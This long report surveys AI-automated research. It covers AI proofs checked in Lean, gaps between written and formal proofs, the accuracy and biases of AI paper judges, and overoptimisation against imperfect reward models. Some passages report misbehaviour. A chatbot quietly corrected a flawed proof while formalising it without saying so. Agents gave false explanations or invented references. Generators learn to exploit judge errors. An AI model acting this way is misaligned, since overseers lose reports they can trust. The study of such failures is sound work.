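Later in November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. Schaul had imagined a sealed system doing this with only a proof checker, but Alpöge was working with the model. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* reports that the Lean code compiled and soon shrank to 300,000 lines, then to 76,000.

These are part of a much larger trend. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), the LessWrong author djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been solved in six months. That is more than the total from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a single year was four.

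AI success in mathematics extends well beyond searching for objects that are easy to test. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up only a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. One might expect AI to do best at finding counterexamples, because a single object can disprove a general claim and a program can often check it quickly. AlphaEvolve's mathematical successes were constructions of a similar kind.

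METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) calls the rate of solving problems from existing lists a crude measure, and the same caution applies to djbinder's count. Mentions in papers measure attention more than importance. The count also covers only questions that people had already stated clearly enough to discuss.

People mostly chose which problems to try. OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems to the model behind the October release, and the model solved roughly 9% of them. Zvi (2026) says in *New Math from OpenAI* that most runs used the same prompt, which told the model to resolve the problem even if it was open. According to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, OpenAI turned to the Millennium Prize Problems, which include Navier–Stokes and Yang–Mills, only after hearing that Anthropic had solved at least one. OpenAI hasn't published which of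 the 4,000 problems its model failed to solve, so it is hard to tell what kinds of problem remain out of reach.

### A final check or a guide

In AlphaEvolve, the evaluator guides the search, because each score affects which programs the system edits next. In several of the mathematical results, Lean was used only after an argument had been found. The model formalised its August arguments after finding them, and the Yang–Mills proof was also written in ordinary language before it was written in Lean. During the search, the model therefore had to judge its own partial arguments. Zvi notes that its published reasoning shows a large share of the effort going into verification.

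Formal checking may have shaped the model's abilities during training, but the model could clearly make long stretches of progress without Lean checking its work. The 2026 results are therefore weaker evidence that a loop needs a verifier at every step. They are still good evidence for having one at the end, where it can keep later work from building on a false result.

Only 127 of the 372 problems solved in OpenAI's October results came with formal code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026). OpenAI later withdrew three manuscripts, and Zvi reports that none of the three had a Lean proof. Three withdrawals are too few to give an error rate, and some mistakes in papers of over 100 pages may take years to find. Still, so few withdrawals under such close attention suggest that the model checked its own work fairly well.

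### Whether the statement is the right one

Lean can confirm that a theorem is true, but people still have to decide whether it is the theorem they wanted. A mathematician must confirm that each formal statement matches the open problem and judge whether the answer matters, as SiliconANGLE (2026) noted of the August results. Sometimes the original problem is unclear. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website of Erdős's problems, had to work out the most sensible version of those Erdős had stated ambiguously, according to Quanta Magazine (2026).

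The Yang–Mills proof led to a dispute of this kind. Arthur Jaffe and Edward Witten's official description of the prize problem excludes "weak-existence (compactness)" unless the proof also establishes properties of the resulting theory. A compactness argument shows that a series of approximations has some limit, but may reveal little about it. The mathematical physicist Peter Woit argues in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that OpenAI proved only this weak kind of existence. The committee, which included Jaffe, judged that the proof meets the existence half of the problem. Both sides could accept every line of the Lean code and still disagree about what the problem requires.

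Easier proofs may make this gap easier to close. A reader commenting on *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026), a post on John D. Cook's blog, points out that people can revise a formal statement more often when proving things about it takes less work. For example, they could prove some simple consequences of a draft definition and see whether any look wrong, though someone still has to recognise the wrong ones.

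### Whether the written proof is the checked one

A valid Lean proof may also differ from the written proof that people read. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave a chatbot a bad proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the correct value is 1. When asked to turn the argument into Lean, the chatbot used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without saying so, and the code compiled. Someone who saw only that result might have concluded that the original argument was sound.

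They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work. In one lemma, the written proof bounds the first m derivatives of a function's transformed version using m + 4 derivatives of the original. The closest Lean result needs m + 5, which makes it weaker, and its proof takes a somewhat different route. This doesn't undermine the main theorem. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Anders Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and that OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

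A research loop can therefore rely on the theorem that Lean checked, but not automatically on every lemma in the accompanying paper. A later system that used the m + 4 bound as an established fact would be relying on a claim that Lean had never verified. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical writing is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which no program can solve in every case. This rules out a perfect automatic translator, but people and programs can still compare particular proofs and find mismatches, as they did here.

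Programs have the same problem in a less exact form. Kong and colleagues note that generated code can run and still implement the wrong algorithm. A test suite catches this error only if someone thought to test for it.

### Right answers with wrong mechanisms

An experiment can confirm a result even when the explanation for it is wrong. Eulig (2026), in *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, gave coding agents a simulated light detector in ice and asked whether the arrival times of photons could distinguish muons from electrons. One good method is to measure the share of photons that arrive within a nanosecond of the first. This share is higher for muons because part of their straight track sends a sharp burst of light toward the detector.

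In five runs, Claude Opus 4.6 got the question and the simulator but no hint about the method. It never found a measure that worked across the full range of distances. Three runs came close by measuring the share of photons in the first 20–25% of each event's own time span. At 10 metres, this share averaged 0.92 for electrons and 0.69 for muons, which separated the particles well. The agents explained that electrons produce a sharper burst of early light.

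The agents' own data showed the opposite. The share of light arriving within a nanosecond of the first photon was 0.37 for muons and 0.17 for electrons. Electron events scored higher on the agents' measure because they contained about eight times as many photons, which made it likely that a few would arrive very late. These late photons lengthened the time span so much that most of the light fell in its first quarter. At 25 metres, where the photon counts were about equal, the measure gave 0.51 for both particles.

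Eulig found right answers with wrong mechanisms in 4 of 20 runs with Claude and 3 of 8 with two Gemini models. The agents could do the analysis when they knew what to look for, as all five Claude agents given the correct formula used it properly. Another five Claude agents were told that electrons would have the higher early share, and all five found from their data that this was wrong. One of them then defended a different measure by claiming that muon arrival times spread over 10–15 nanoseconds, although its own figure at 10 metres was 6.73 nanoseconds.

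Wrong explanations are especially harmful in a loop because it may use them to choose its next experiment. An agent that accepted the electron explanation would predict that its measure keeps working at 25 metres, and might build later work on it.

Eulig suggests using each explanation to predict the result of an experiment under conditions that the agent didn't use to support it, and then running that experiment. This check caught four of the seven cases. Catching the other three required a comparison with the correct measure, which nobody would have in a new area of research. Eulig designed both checks after classifying the runs, so catching all seven is weak evidence of how well they would work on new ones. The study used one simulation, one person's classifications and models that are now several releases old. It shows that this failure happens, but not how common it is in current systems.

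Benchmarks can reward a related failure. In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026), researchers removed the data that supported the expected answer, and Claude agents still received 77% of the credit. Only 35% of those runs said that the data couldn't settle the question, and 84% of the runs that did gave the expected answer anyway. The agents probably relied on background knowledge, which would help much less with a question nobody has answered.

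### What each check costs

A finished Lean proof is easy to check, but producing one can be slow. In a statement quoted in *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026), OpenAI says that its models wrote the Yang–Mills proof on 9 September and that the formalisation was complete 37 days later, on 16 October. The committee accepted it after another 25 days. Formalising the Navier–Stokes proof cost $1 million to $2 million in computing, according to another comment on John D. Cook's blog, but the comment gives no source.

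The translation can cost far more than coming up with the idea. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, Zvi quotes OpenAI's estimate that finding all ten August solutions cost about $2,000 in tokens. The October solutions each took about three hours of computing on average. Harder problems can take much more computing. The Navier–Stokes effort used about 10,000 agents over 88 hours, according to The Next Web.

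Small training runs are cheap and quick. The AI Scientist spent $10 to $15 a paper, including experiments, and ARIS ran more than 20 experiments in a night. Larger models take longer. A-Evolve-Training's four rounds took several weeks and covered only the later stages of training. A full training run for a frontier model can take months and occupy a large share of a company's chips. If each run took three months, a loop that did them one after another would get four results a year, compared with more than 7,000 at ARIS's pace.

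Laboratory experiments can be slow even with more computing, because cells have to grow and materials have to be made. AlphaEvolve excludes problems that need manual experiments because it requires an automatic evaluator. A simulator can replace some laboratory work, but the accuracy of its results depends on how well it models the world.

### Between mathematics and biology

AI research has some of the advantages of mathematics. Small experiments take little compute, and researchers can test some results directly, such as a faster kernel. But they usually want to know how a method will work in a very large model, and a small experiment gives only indirect evidence about that.

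Suppose that method A leaves a small model with an error of 1.00 and method B leaves it with 1.10. Each tenfold increase in size cuts A's error by 20% and B's by 25%:

| Model size | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| 10 times larger | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| 100 times larger | 0.64 | 0.62 |

With these invented numbers, a loop could make the wrong choice from accurate experiments. If it tested only the first two sizes and kept the winner, it would discard the method that is better for large models. Fitting a trend through several sizes would work better, since B is clearly catching up. But that works only if the trend continues, and some methods help small models by fixing a weakness that larger ones don't have.

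Eulig's test could help here too. An explanation of why a method works should predict whether the method's advantage will grow or shrink with size, and a medium-sized run can test that prediction before anyone pays for a large one. Passing the test would make the explanation more credible, but the method could still fail at the next size up.

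## How accurately AI systems judge research

Many research ideas can't be tested quickly and automatically, so an AI system that produces and grades its own research has to rely on judges to decide which ideas to try and which results to trust. A judge may have to assess a proposal before work begins, evaluate a finished paper, or check whether the evidence behind a paper supports its claims. Models are much better at some of these tasks than others.

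### Proposals

A judge that rejects a bad idea before the experiment saves running it. Early results were close to guessing. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, tested whether models could tell the ideas that experts rated highest from those they rated lowest. The best model agreed with the experts about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But two halves of the expert group agreed with each other only 56% of the time, so no judge could have scored well.

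*SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test built from papers submitted to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference whose reviewers give each paper a separate score for soundness. From 35,209 submissions, Ho and colleagues kept papers whose reviewers were confident and agreed closely. They labelled a paper sound if its average soundness score was 3 or more and unsound if it was 2 or less, and dropped the rest. A language model then extracted each paper's hypothesis and experimental plan without the results, which gave 1,099 proposals, 641 sound and 458 unsound.

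Twelve models classified every proposal, first with a standard prompt and then with a strict one that told them to answer "unsound" unless the idea and design were clearly strong. For some of the models, the table shows the percentage of proposals each one approved.

| Model | Sound, standard prompt | Unsound, standard prompt | Sound, strict prompt | Unsound, strict prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
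| GPT-4o | 98.9 | 94.5 | 25.0 | 12.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.1 | 74.0 | 35.9 | 10.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2 | 71.8 | 66.4 | 27.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 74.6 | 35.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Average of all twelve | 91.8 | 74.0 | 36.2 | 19.9 |

With the standard prompt, the models approved about three-quarters of the unsound proposals, a tendency Ho and colleagues call an optimism bias. The strict prompt mostly replaced false approvals with false rejections, and GPT-5.4 rejected every proposal. Claude Opus 4.6 did better with the strict prompt, so some of the failure comes from a model's threshold for approval rather than an inability to detect flaws.

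The ICLR reviewers had seen the results, so their soundness scores may partly reflect how the experiments turned out. To check this, twelve machine-learning researchers judged 327 of the proposals from the hypothesis and plan alone. With the standard prompt, the models approved 65% of the proposals that these researchers called unsound, almost the same rate as with the ICLR labels. Each proposal went to only one researcher, so we don't know how often two researchers would have agreed, or how well a person would score on the test.

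The models notice severe flaws but often miss subtler ones. When Ho and colleagues inserted a glaring mismatch between hypothesis and experiment into 100 sound proposals, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. But even an evaluator that could look up related papers approved 66% of unsound proposals at its most balanced setting.

Newer models did better than older ones from the same company. GPT-4o rejected 5.5% of the unsound proposals and GPT-5.4 rejected 64.6%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected 13.8% and Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected 26.0%. These models are all several releases old, and current ones may well be more accurate. But some weaknesses appear only when someone runs the experiment, which limits how accurate any judge can be from the plan alone.

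### Finished papers

In 2024, Lu and colleagues tested the AI Scientist's automated reviewer on 500 papers submitted to ICLR 2022. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on accepted and rejected papers, was 65%. They estimated that human reviewers score 66%, based on an experiment in which two NeurIPS committees reviewed the same papers. The automated reviewer accepted 31% of the papers it should have rejected, while human reviewers accepted 17%.

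In 2025, human reviewers judged three workshop submissions from the later version, the AI Scientist-v2, and one was accepted. This showed that an AI system could write an acceptable workshop paper, but three submissions are too few to show how good its typical work was.

More recent AI reviewers agree with people more often. *AppliedScientist* (2026) puts an AI reviewer inside a loop that revises papers. On 300 ICLR papers, the reviewer matched the conference's decision 76.2% of the time, and its ratings correlated with the average human rating at 0.57. With a different underlying model, the figures fell to 67.2% and 0.48.

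OpenAIReview running on GPT-5.5 achieved the highest accuracy, 83%, but on an easier test. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) paired ICLR and NeurIPS papers that had very good records with ones that had very poor records, judged by citations, conference decisions, reviewers' scores or a mix of these. They counted the AI reviewer's comments on each paper, rather than asking it for a score, and treated the paper with more comments as the weaker of the pair. When the pair was a highlighted paper and a rejected one, accuracy was only 66%, and the margin of error included 50%, the accuracy expected from guessing.

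AI systems find it even harder to tell the best accepted papers from the rest. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026) tested how GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 rated 300 ICLR 2026 submissions. These were split equally among rejected papers, papers accepted as posters, and oral presentations, which ICLR gives to its best papers. All three models rated accepted papers higher than rejected ones, but none separated orals from posters. Human ratings did, with a median of 6.5 for orals and 5.33 for posters. The comparison favours people, because the conference used those same human ratings to choose the orals.

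In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 individual criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. The best AI reviewer, which ran on GPT-5.2, made correct criticisms 86% of the time, compared with 92% for the papers' top-rated human reviewers. But 60% of its criticisms were correct, significant and backed by enough evidence, compared with 48% for the top-rated humans. About a quarter of the AI criticisms raised something no human reviewer had.

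At the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), an AI system reviewed all 22,977 papers that went to full review in less than a day, for under $1 each. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey in which participants rated the AI reviews above human ones for finding technical errors, but also thought they made too much of minor issues. Among committee members, 49% said the AI had missed points a person would probably have caught. The survey was voluntary, so the responses may not be typical.

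### Errors with a known answer

An AI judge can agree with a conference's decision on a paper without having found what is wrong with the paper. Researchers can test whether it finds such problems by giving it papers with known errors.

In 2025, the SPOT benchmark tested whether AI models could find 91 errors that authors had confirmed in 83 published papers. According to *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), no model found more than 21.1% of them, and at best 6.1% of the errors a model reported were among the 91. In 2026, researchers tested systems on errors they had planted in papers, and the best systems found most of them. Nguyen and colleagues' best system found 71.6%. Better models explain part of the rise, but planted errors may also be easier to find than errors that authors and reviewers missed.

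*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of twelve systems on 357 errors planted in 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The errors ranged from subtle to blatant and involved mathematics, numbers, citations or general matters such as a mismatch between methods and results. The best system found 70.6% of the errors in astrophysics and 81.1% in machine learning. Most systems raised false alarms less than 10% of the time. The choice of model mattered most, with three leading models given the same short prompt differing by about 50 percentage points in the share of errors they found.

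Tools helped when they gave the judge something to check against. On the astrophysics papers, Claude Opus 4.7 found 79% of the numerical errors by reading alone and 91% when it could run code. Skepthical, which Zubeldia and colleagues built to retrieve and read the cited papers, caught 47% of citation errors, while no other system caught more than 27%. It had no such advantage in machine learning, possibly because the models already knew the literature. Grounding can therefore improve a judge as well as a generator, but mainly when it supplies something the model doesn't already know.

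Missing information is harder to notice than a wrong statement. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, some by changing the text and others by deleting parts of it. The best system found 71. Seven errors were missed by every system, all of them deletions. In one paper, for example, Litvak had removed the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions, and no system flagged the omission.

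### Whether the evidence supports the claims

All of these judges worked mainly from the manuscript. This is risky when AI systems grade their own research, because an agent can write up an experiment it never ran. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters with ResearchArena, a simple framework in which an agent chooses an idea, runs the experiments and writes a paper. Three coding agents, Claude Code (running Opus 4.6), Codex (GPT-5.4) and Kimi Code (K2.5), made three attempts each at each of 13 computer-science topics, producing 117 papers.

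The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which reads only the manuscript, scored Claude Code's papers about the same as human submissions to ICLR 2025. Claude Code's papers averaged 5.45 out of 10, and a sample of the human submissions averaged 5.42 after weighting for the conference's acceptance rate.

The three agents then reviewed all the papers with access to the code, logs and results. Average scores fell by 0.85 points for Claude Code, 0.42 for Codex and 0.86 for Kimi Code. Zhang and colleagues also inspected every paper by hand and found three main problems:

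| Percentage of papers with | Claude Code | Codex | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims that don't match the code or results | 31 | 5 | 77 |
| Invented or inaccurate references | 36 | 8 | 72 |
| Too few experiments to support the claims | 26 | 41 | 82 |

They concluded that none of the 117 papers would meet the standard of a top conference.

The scores may have fallen simply because the second set of reviewers, who used different instructions, were stricter. They also never reviewed the human papers, some of which might have lost points if anyone had checked their code. The hand inspection is stronger evidence, because checking whether a number in a paper matches the results file takes little judgment. It found that four in ten of Codex's papers had too little evidence, even though Codex rarely invented anything.

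The manuscript-only scores were a poor measure of quality even for human-written papers. Human reviewers scored accepted ICLR papers 1.52 points higher than rejected ones on average, while the Stanford reviewer scored them only 0.25 points higher. Other papers can therefore get an average score close to that of human-written papers even when their quality is very different.

Several systems now automatically compare claims with evidence. In *RECLAIM* (2026), which tests whether agents can reproduce published results, an auditing agent looks for the command that produced each number. It searches the logs for signs that the command ran, searches the code for hard-coded results, and checks that the scoring code measures what the paper reports. ReAgent, from *Beyond the Text* (2026), reads and runs an agent's code to find claims that the code doesn't support.

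*DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes a direct way to measure how accurate such auditors are. Researchers corrupt 25 of 50 claims from an agent's report and check which of the corrupted claims the auditor can identify from the research records. Tests like this cover mismatches between a paper and its records. They don't cover badly designed experiments that are reported faithfully, or correct results with the wrong explanation, like those in the light-detector study.

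### Biases of model judges

Random errors tend to cancel out over many judgements, but a bias favours the same kind of work every time. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) measured three biases that researchers still test for in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. Their figures are for models long out of date, but their methods remain useful.

Position bias is a preference for whichever answer comes first or last. Researchers measure it by showing a judge two answers, swapping their order, and counting how often the verdict stays the same. GPT-4 gave the same verdict 65% of the time. Researchers measure length bias by padding an answer with repetition and checking whether the judge prefers the longer version. GPT-3.5 did in 91% of cases and GPT-4 in 9%.

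Self-preference, a judge model's bias towards its own writing, is hard to measure because that writing may be better. Researchers compare how often the judge prefers its own answers with how often people prefer them. GPT-4 chose its own answers about 10 percentage points more often than people did, although Zheng and colleagues thought their data too limited to show whether this was self-preference. Using judge models from several companies reduces the risk. Zubeldia and colleagues did this when deciding which reviews had found the planted errors.

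AI judges of research also tend to be lenient. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) cites a benchmark in which most of the twelve models rated papers higher than human reviewers did. If a judge inflates every paper's score by the same amount, its ranking doesn't change, but a system that uses the judge to keep every paper above a fixed score will keep too many.

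Writing style also affects the scores AI reviewers give. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite papers without adding any experiments, and AI reviewers scored the rewritten papers 0.45 points higher on average. A system that optimises for such a judge's scores could learn to raise them through rewriting alone.

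The newest models are biased towards criticizing a paper's appendix. Ghosh, Saim and Jiang (2026), in *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix*, tested four models, including GPT-6-Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. On ICLR 2027 submissions, 62% of their criticisms involved the appendix, compared with 8.4% of human criticisms from 2021 to 2024. The share for the older GPT-5 was below 30%. Some of the gap between models and humans may come from the choice of papers, because the models were given papers with appendices of at least 15 pages, while the minimum for the human sample was 10.

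The models almost never criticised the opening pages, where a paper explains its problem and why it matters. Reading the appendix carefully is useful because it can uncover real errors, but a system that relied on such a judge to grade its own research would get detailed advice about statistics and little about whether the project was worth doing.

### How often human reviewers agree

Most of these tests use human verdicts as the right answer, and those verdicts vary a lot. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. Kim and colleagues note that each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. If each had accepted a quarter of the papers at random, it would have rejected about three-quarters of the other's choices. The reviewers therefore did better than chance, but the conference program still depended heavily on which committee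 chose it.

This limits how well even a perfect judge can score. Suppose each reviewer's rating is the paper's true quality plus an independent error, and the ratings of two reviewers have a correlation of r. A judge that knew the true quality would have a correlation of only √r with one reviewer. With the average of k reviewers, it would reach

√(kr / (1 + (k − 1)r))

If r is 0.25, the limit is 0.5 for one reviewer and about 0.76 for the average of four. The AppliedScientist reviewer's 0.57 is therefore better than it looks when compared with a perfect score of 1.

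An AI judge can exceed this limit by learning to copy mistakes that reviewers share. For example, if reviewers overrate fashionable topics, a judge that does the same will agree with them more than an accurate one would, even though its judgements are worse.

People agree more about facts than about importance. In Kim and colleagues' study, pairs of scientists agreed 86% of the time on whether a criticism was correct, but only 60% of the time on how significant it was. Researchers can measure fairly precisely how well a model finds errors, but they have no equally firm standard for how well it identifies important work.

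### What a judge's approval is worth

The share of approved ideas that are good depends on both the judge's accuracy and the share of good ideas among those it judges. Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 research ideas, of which 5% are good. A judge that approves 80% of good ideas and 20% of bad ones will approve 40 of the 50 good ideas and 190 of the 950 bad ones. Only 40 of the 230 approved ideas, or about 17%, are good.

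SoundnessBench doesn't show how unreliable a model's approvals become when few proposals are sound, because 58% of its proposals are sound. About 63% of the proposals the average model approves there are sound. If only 5% of a loop's proposals were sound, and models approved sound and unsound proposals at the same rates as on the benchmark, only 6% of the average model's approved proposals would be sound, and 10% of GPT-5.4's. Nobody knows what share of a typical loop's proposals are sound, and it probably varies a lot between fields.

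A weak filter may still be enough if experiments are quick to run. The judge in the example cut 1,000 ideas to 230 and lost only ten good ones, so a system that can run 230 small experiments overnight can use the results to pick out the good ideas. If each idea needs months of laboratory work, testing the 190 bad ideas the judge approved would waste years of work.

A second judge helps a lot if its errors are independent of the first judge's. Suppose it has the same accuracy and the loop keeps only ideas that both judges pass. Of the 40 good ideas that the first judge passed, the second passes 80%, or 32. Of the 190 bad ones, it passes 20%, or 38. As a result, 46% of the approved ideas are good.

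If the judges tend to make the same mistakes, the gain is much smaller. For two judges that each pass a share p of some group of ideas, with a correlation of c between their verdicts within that group, the share that both pass is

p² + c·p(1 − p)

With c = 0.5, both judges pass 12% of the bad ideas instead of 4%, and 72% of the good ones instead of 64%.

| Judges | Good ideas passed | Bad ideas passed | Good share of those passed |
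|---|---|---|---|
| One | 40 | 190 | 17% |
| Two, independent errors | 32 | 38 | 46% |
| Two, correlation of 0.5 | 36 | 114 | 24% |
| Two that always agree | 40 | 190 | 17% |

AI judges seem to share many of their errors. Baumann and colleagues found a correlation of 0.49 between the scores of different AI reviewers, but only 0.15 between AI and human scores. Good judges rating the same papers should agree to some extent, so 0.49 does not directly measure shared errors. But the much lower correlation with human scores suggests that the AI reviewers agree partly for reasons other than recognizing what people value.

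Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern in written criticisms. When they paired criticisms from two AI reviewers of the same paper, 21% of the pairs made the same point, compared with 3% for two human reviewers. The AI reviewers could each make at most five criticisms, and this limit probably caused some of the overlap by pushing them towards the same obvious problems.

Combining judges works better for finding errors, because only one of them has to notice each error. The best single system in Litvak's test found 71 of 100 errors, and all 11 together found 93. Nguyen and colleagues improved from 71.6% to 83.3% by combining six models. Litvak's systems still missed seven errors in a hundred because some errors were hard for all of them. If they had missed errors independently, together they would have missed fewer than one in a thousand. Combining systems also adds together their false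 alarms, which Litvak didn't measure.

### Human checking as a scarce resource

People and models make different mistakes, so people are valuable as second judges, but there are not enough of them. For its 2026 conference, AAAI received more than 30,000 submissions, about twice as many as the year before, and needed over 28,000 committee members, nearly three times the previous year's number.

Theoretical computer science faces the same pressure. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), one of the field's leading conferences, received about 800 submissions for each of its two previous editions. The public list for 2027 showed 1,665 submissions in November 2026. If the total reviewing time stayed the same, each paper would get less than half as much time as before.

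The programme committee says in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Its experimental rules limit each author to five submissions, make submissions public under their authors' names, and require a video of an author explaining the work. Authors and reviewers may both use AI. The rules place more of the burden of careless submissions on their authors, instead of leaving most of it to reviewers.

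A research loop could produce papers far faster than any conference's authors. The FARS system wrote 100 papers in 228 hours. In a study by Kim and colleagues, scientists took an average of 4.3 hours to rate the reviews of one paper. At that rate, rating the reviews of FARS's 100 papers would take 430 hours, almost twice as long as the system took to write the papers.

AI judges can save human time by screening papers first. At Agents4Science, a conference for papers written mainly by AI agents, three AI reviewers scored 253 submissions, and only the 79 with the best averages went to human experts. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026) reports that the experts, who didn't see the AI reviews, accepted 48 of the 79. The screening cut the experts' reading by more than two-thirds. Because they didn't review the other 174, we don't know how many good papers the AI reviewers turned away.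 Experts could estimate that number with a modest amount of extra reading by reviewing a random sample of the rejected papers.

Human reviews are also becoming less independent of AI ones. Baumann and colleagues cite an analysis that classed 21% of ICLR 2026 reviews as fully AI-generated. Ghosh and colleagues found that 6% of the criticisms in posted reviews involved the appendix in 2024, and 28% did in 2026, after the release of models that often produce such criticisms. They think the most likely explanation is that reviewers are using those models. A person who copies a model's list of weaknesses adds little as a second judge, because another instance of the model may already have produced the same list.

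## What happens when a system optimises against an imperfect judge

Most tests of AI judges use papers or proposals that nobody picked for their scores. Judging is harder in a research loop, which produces many candidates, keeps the ones that score highest, and may then train on them. The candidates it keeps are therefore the ones the judge is most likely to have overrated.

### How selection finds a judge's mistakes

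Suppose a loop produces 100 candidates whose true quality follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The judge's score is the true quality plus random noise with a standard deviation of 3. This judge is weak but not useless, since it scores the better of two random candidates higher 60% of the time.

Variances add, so the scores have a variance of 1² + 3² = 10 and a standard deviation of about 3.16. The highest of 100 draws from a bell curve is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner scores about 2.51 × 3.16 = 7.9. Quality accounts for a tenth of the variance in the scores and, on average, a tenth of the winner's score. The winner's true quality is therefore about 0.8, while that of the best candidate in the batch is about 2.5.

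The loop still does better than a random pick, which would be worth 0. A bigger batch would help a little more. With 10,000 candidates, the winner would score about 12.2 and be worth about 1.2. Noise of this kind makes the scores far too high, but extra selection never makes the true result worse.

A judge that is almost always right can do more damage. Suppose it scores 999 of every 1,000 candidates exactly right, but gives the other one a 10 because of some feature, although its quality is only average.

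| Candidates | Chance that at least one fools the judge | Winner's average score | Winner's average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 10% | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 7.5 | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | Almost 100% | 10.0 | 0.0 |

If researchers tested this judge on 100 ordinary candidates, they would probably find no errors. Yet a loop that used it to choose among 10,000 would do no better than picking at random, even though the judge's scores would be higher than ever. Training on the scores can cause the same failure sooner, because the generator learns to produce more of what the judge overrates.

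### Overoptimisation curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they replaced people with a large reward model (a model that scores answers) and treated its scores as the truth. They then trained smaller reward models on its preferences between pairs of answers and used these as the imperfect judges.

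They optimised against each judge in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the generator writes n answers and the judge picks one. In reinforcement learning, the generator itself changes to produce high-scoring answers more often. With both methods, the true score rose and then fell while the judge's score kept climbing. Two formulas fitted the true score well:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

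R is the gain in true score over the original generator. The distance d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised outputs and the original ones, so it measures how far optimisation has moved the generator. The constant α describes how quickly the true score improves at first, and β describes how quickly the judge's errors reduce the gain. Both constants depend on the judge and differ between the two methods.

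For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. With 100 candidates it is 3.6, so d, its square root, is about 1.9. The best-of-n formula peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance. If the true score peaked at 100 candidates, the gain would therefore not disappear until about 5 million. Gao and colleagues tested only up to 60,000, but they had chosen the formula using data up to 1,000 and it predicted the rest correctly. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). Reinforcement learning moved the generator much further from its starting point for the same improvement, but it reached a higher true score before that score began to fall.

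Larger judges had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimisation. Judges trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger generator's true score started higher but peaked at almost the same distance. Gao and colleagues think the true score fell mainly because optimisation produced answers unlike those the judge had trained on. The first example shows why independent bell-curve noise couldn't explain the fall.

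Removing the separate judge doesn't solve the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) studied methods that train a generator directly on preferences. The same formula used for reinforcement learning also described how often GPT-4 preferred the resulting answers.

More recent work explains how the turning point depends on the judge's training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, show that the largest possible gain grows roughly in proportion to

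√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the judge and K is the largest KL divergence allowed. The log M comes from a simple limit. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, so the most they can do is identify the best of those, and the best of 2M draws from a bell curve improves very slowly as M grows. Raising K much beyond log M gains nothing and risks overoptimisation.

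Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter model supplying the true scores and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons (M). The peak gain followed √log M closely, but log M itself often fitted almost as well, so the slow growth is better established than the exact formula. Increasing the comparisons 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises √log M by only 40%. This matters for research because each extra comparison may need an expert's time or an experiment.

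Both sets of experiments used a model in place of human judgement. Gao and colleagues also warned that their generators were too weak to manipulate a judge deliberately, and that the curves might not hold for models that could.

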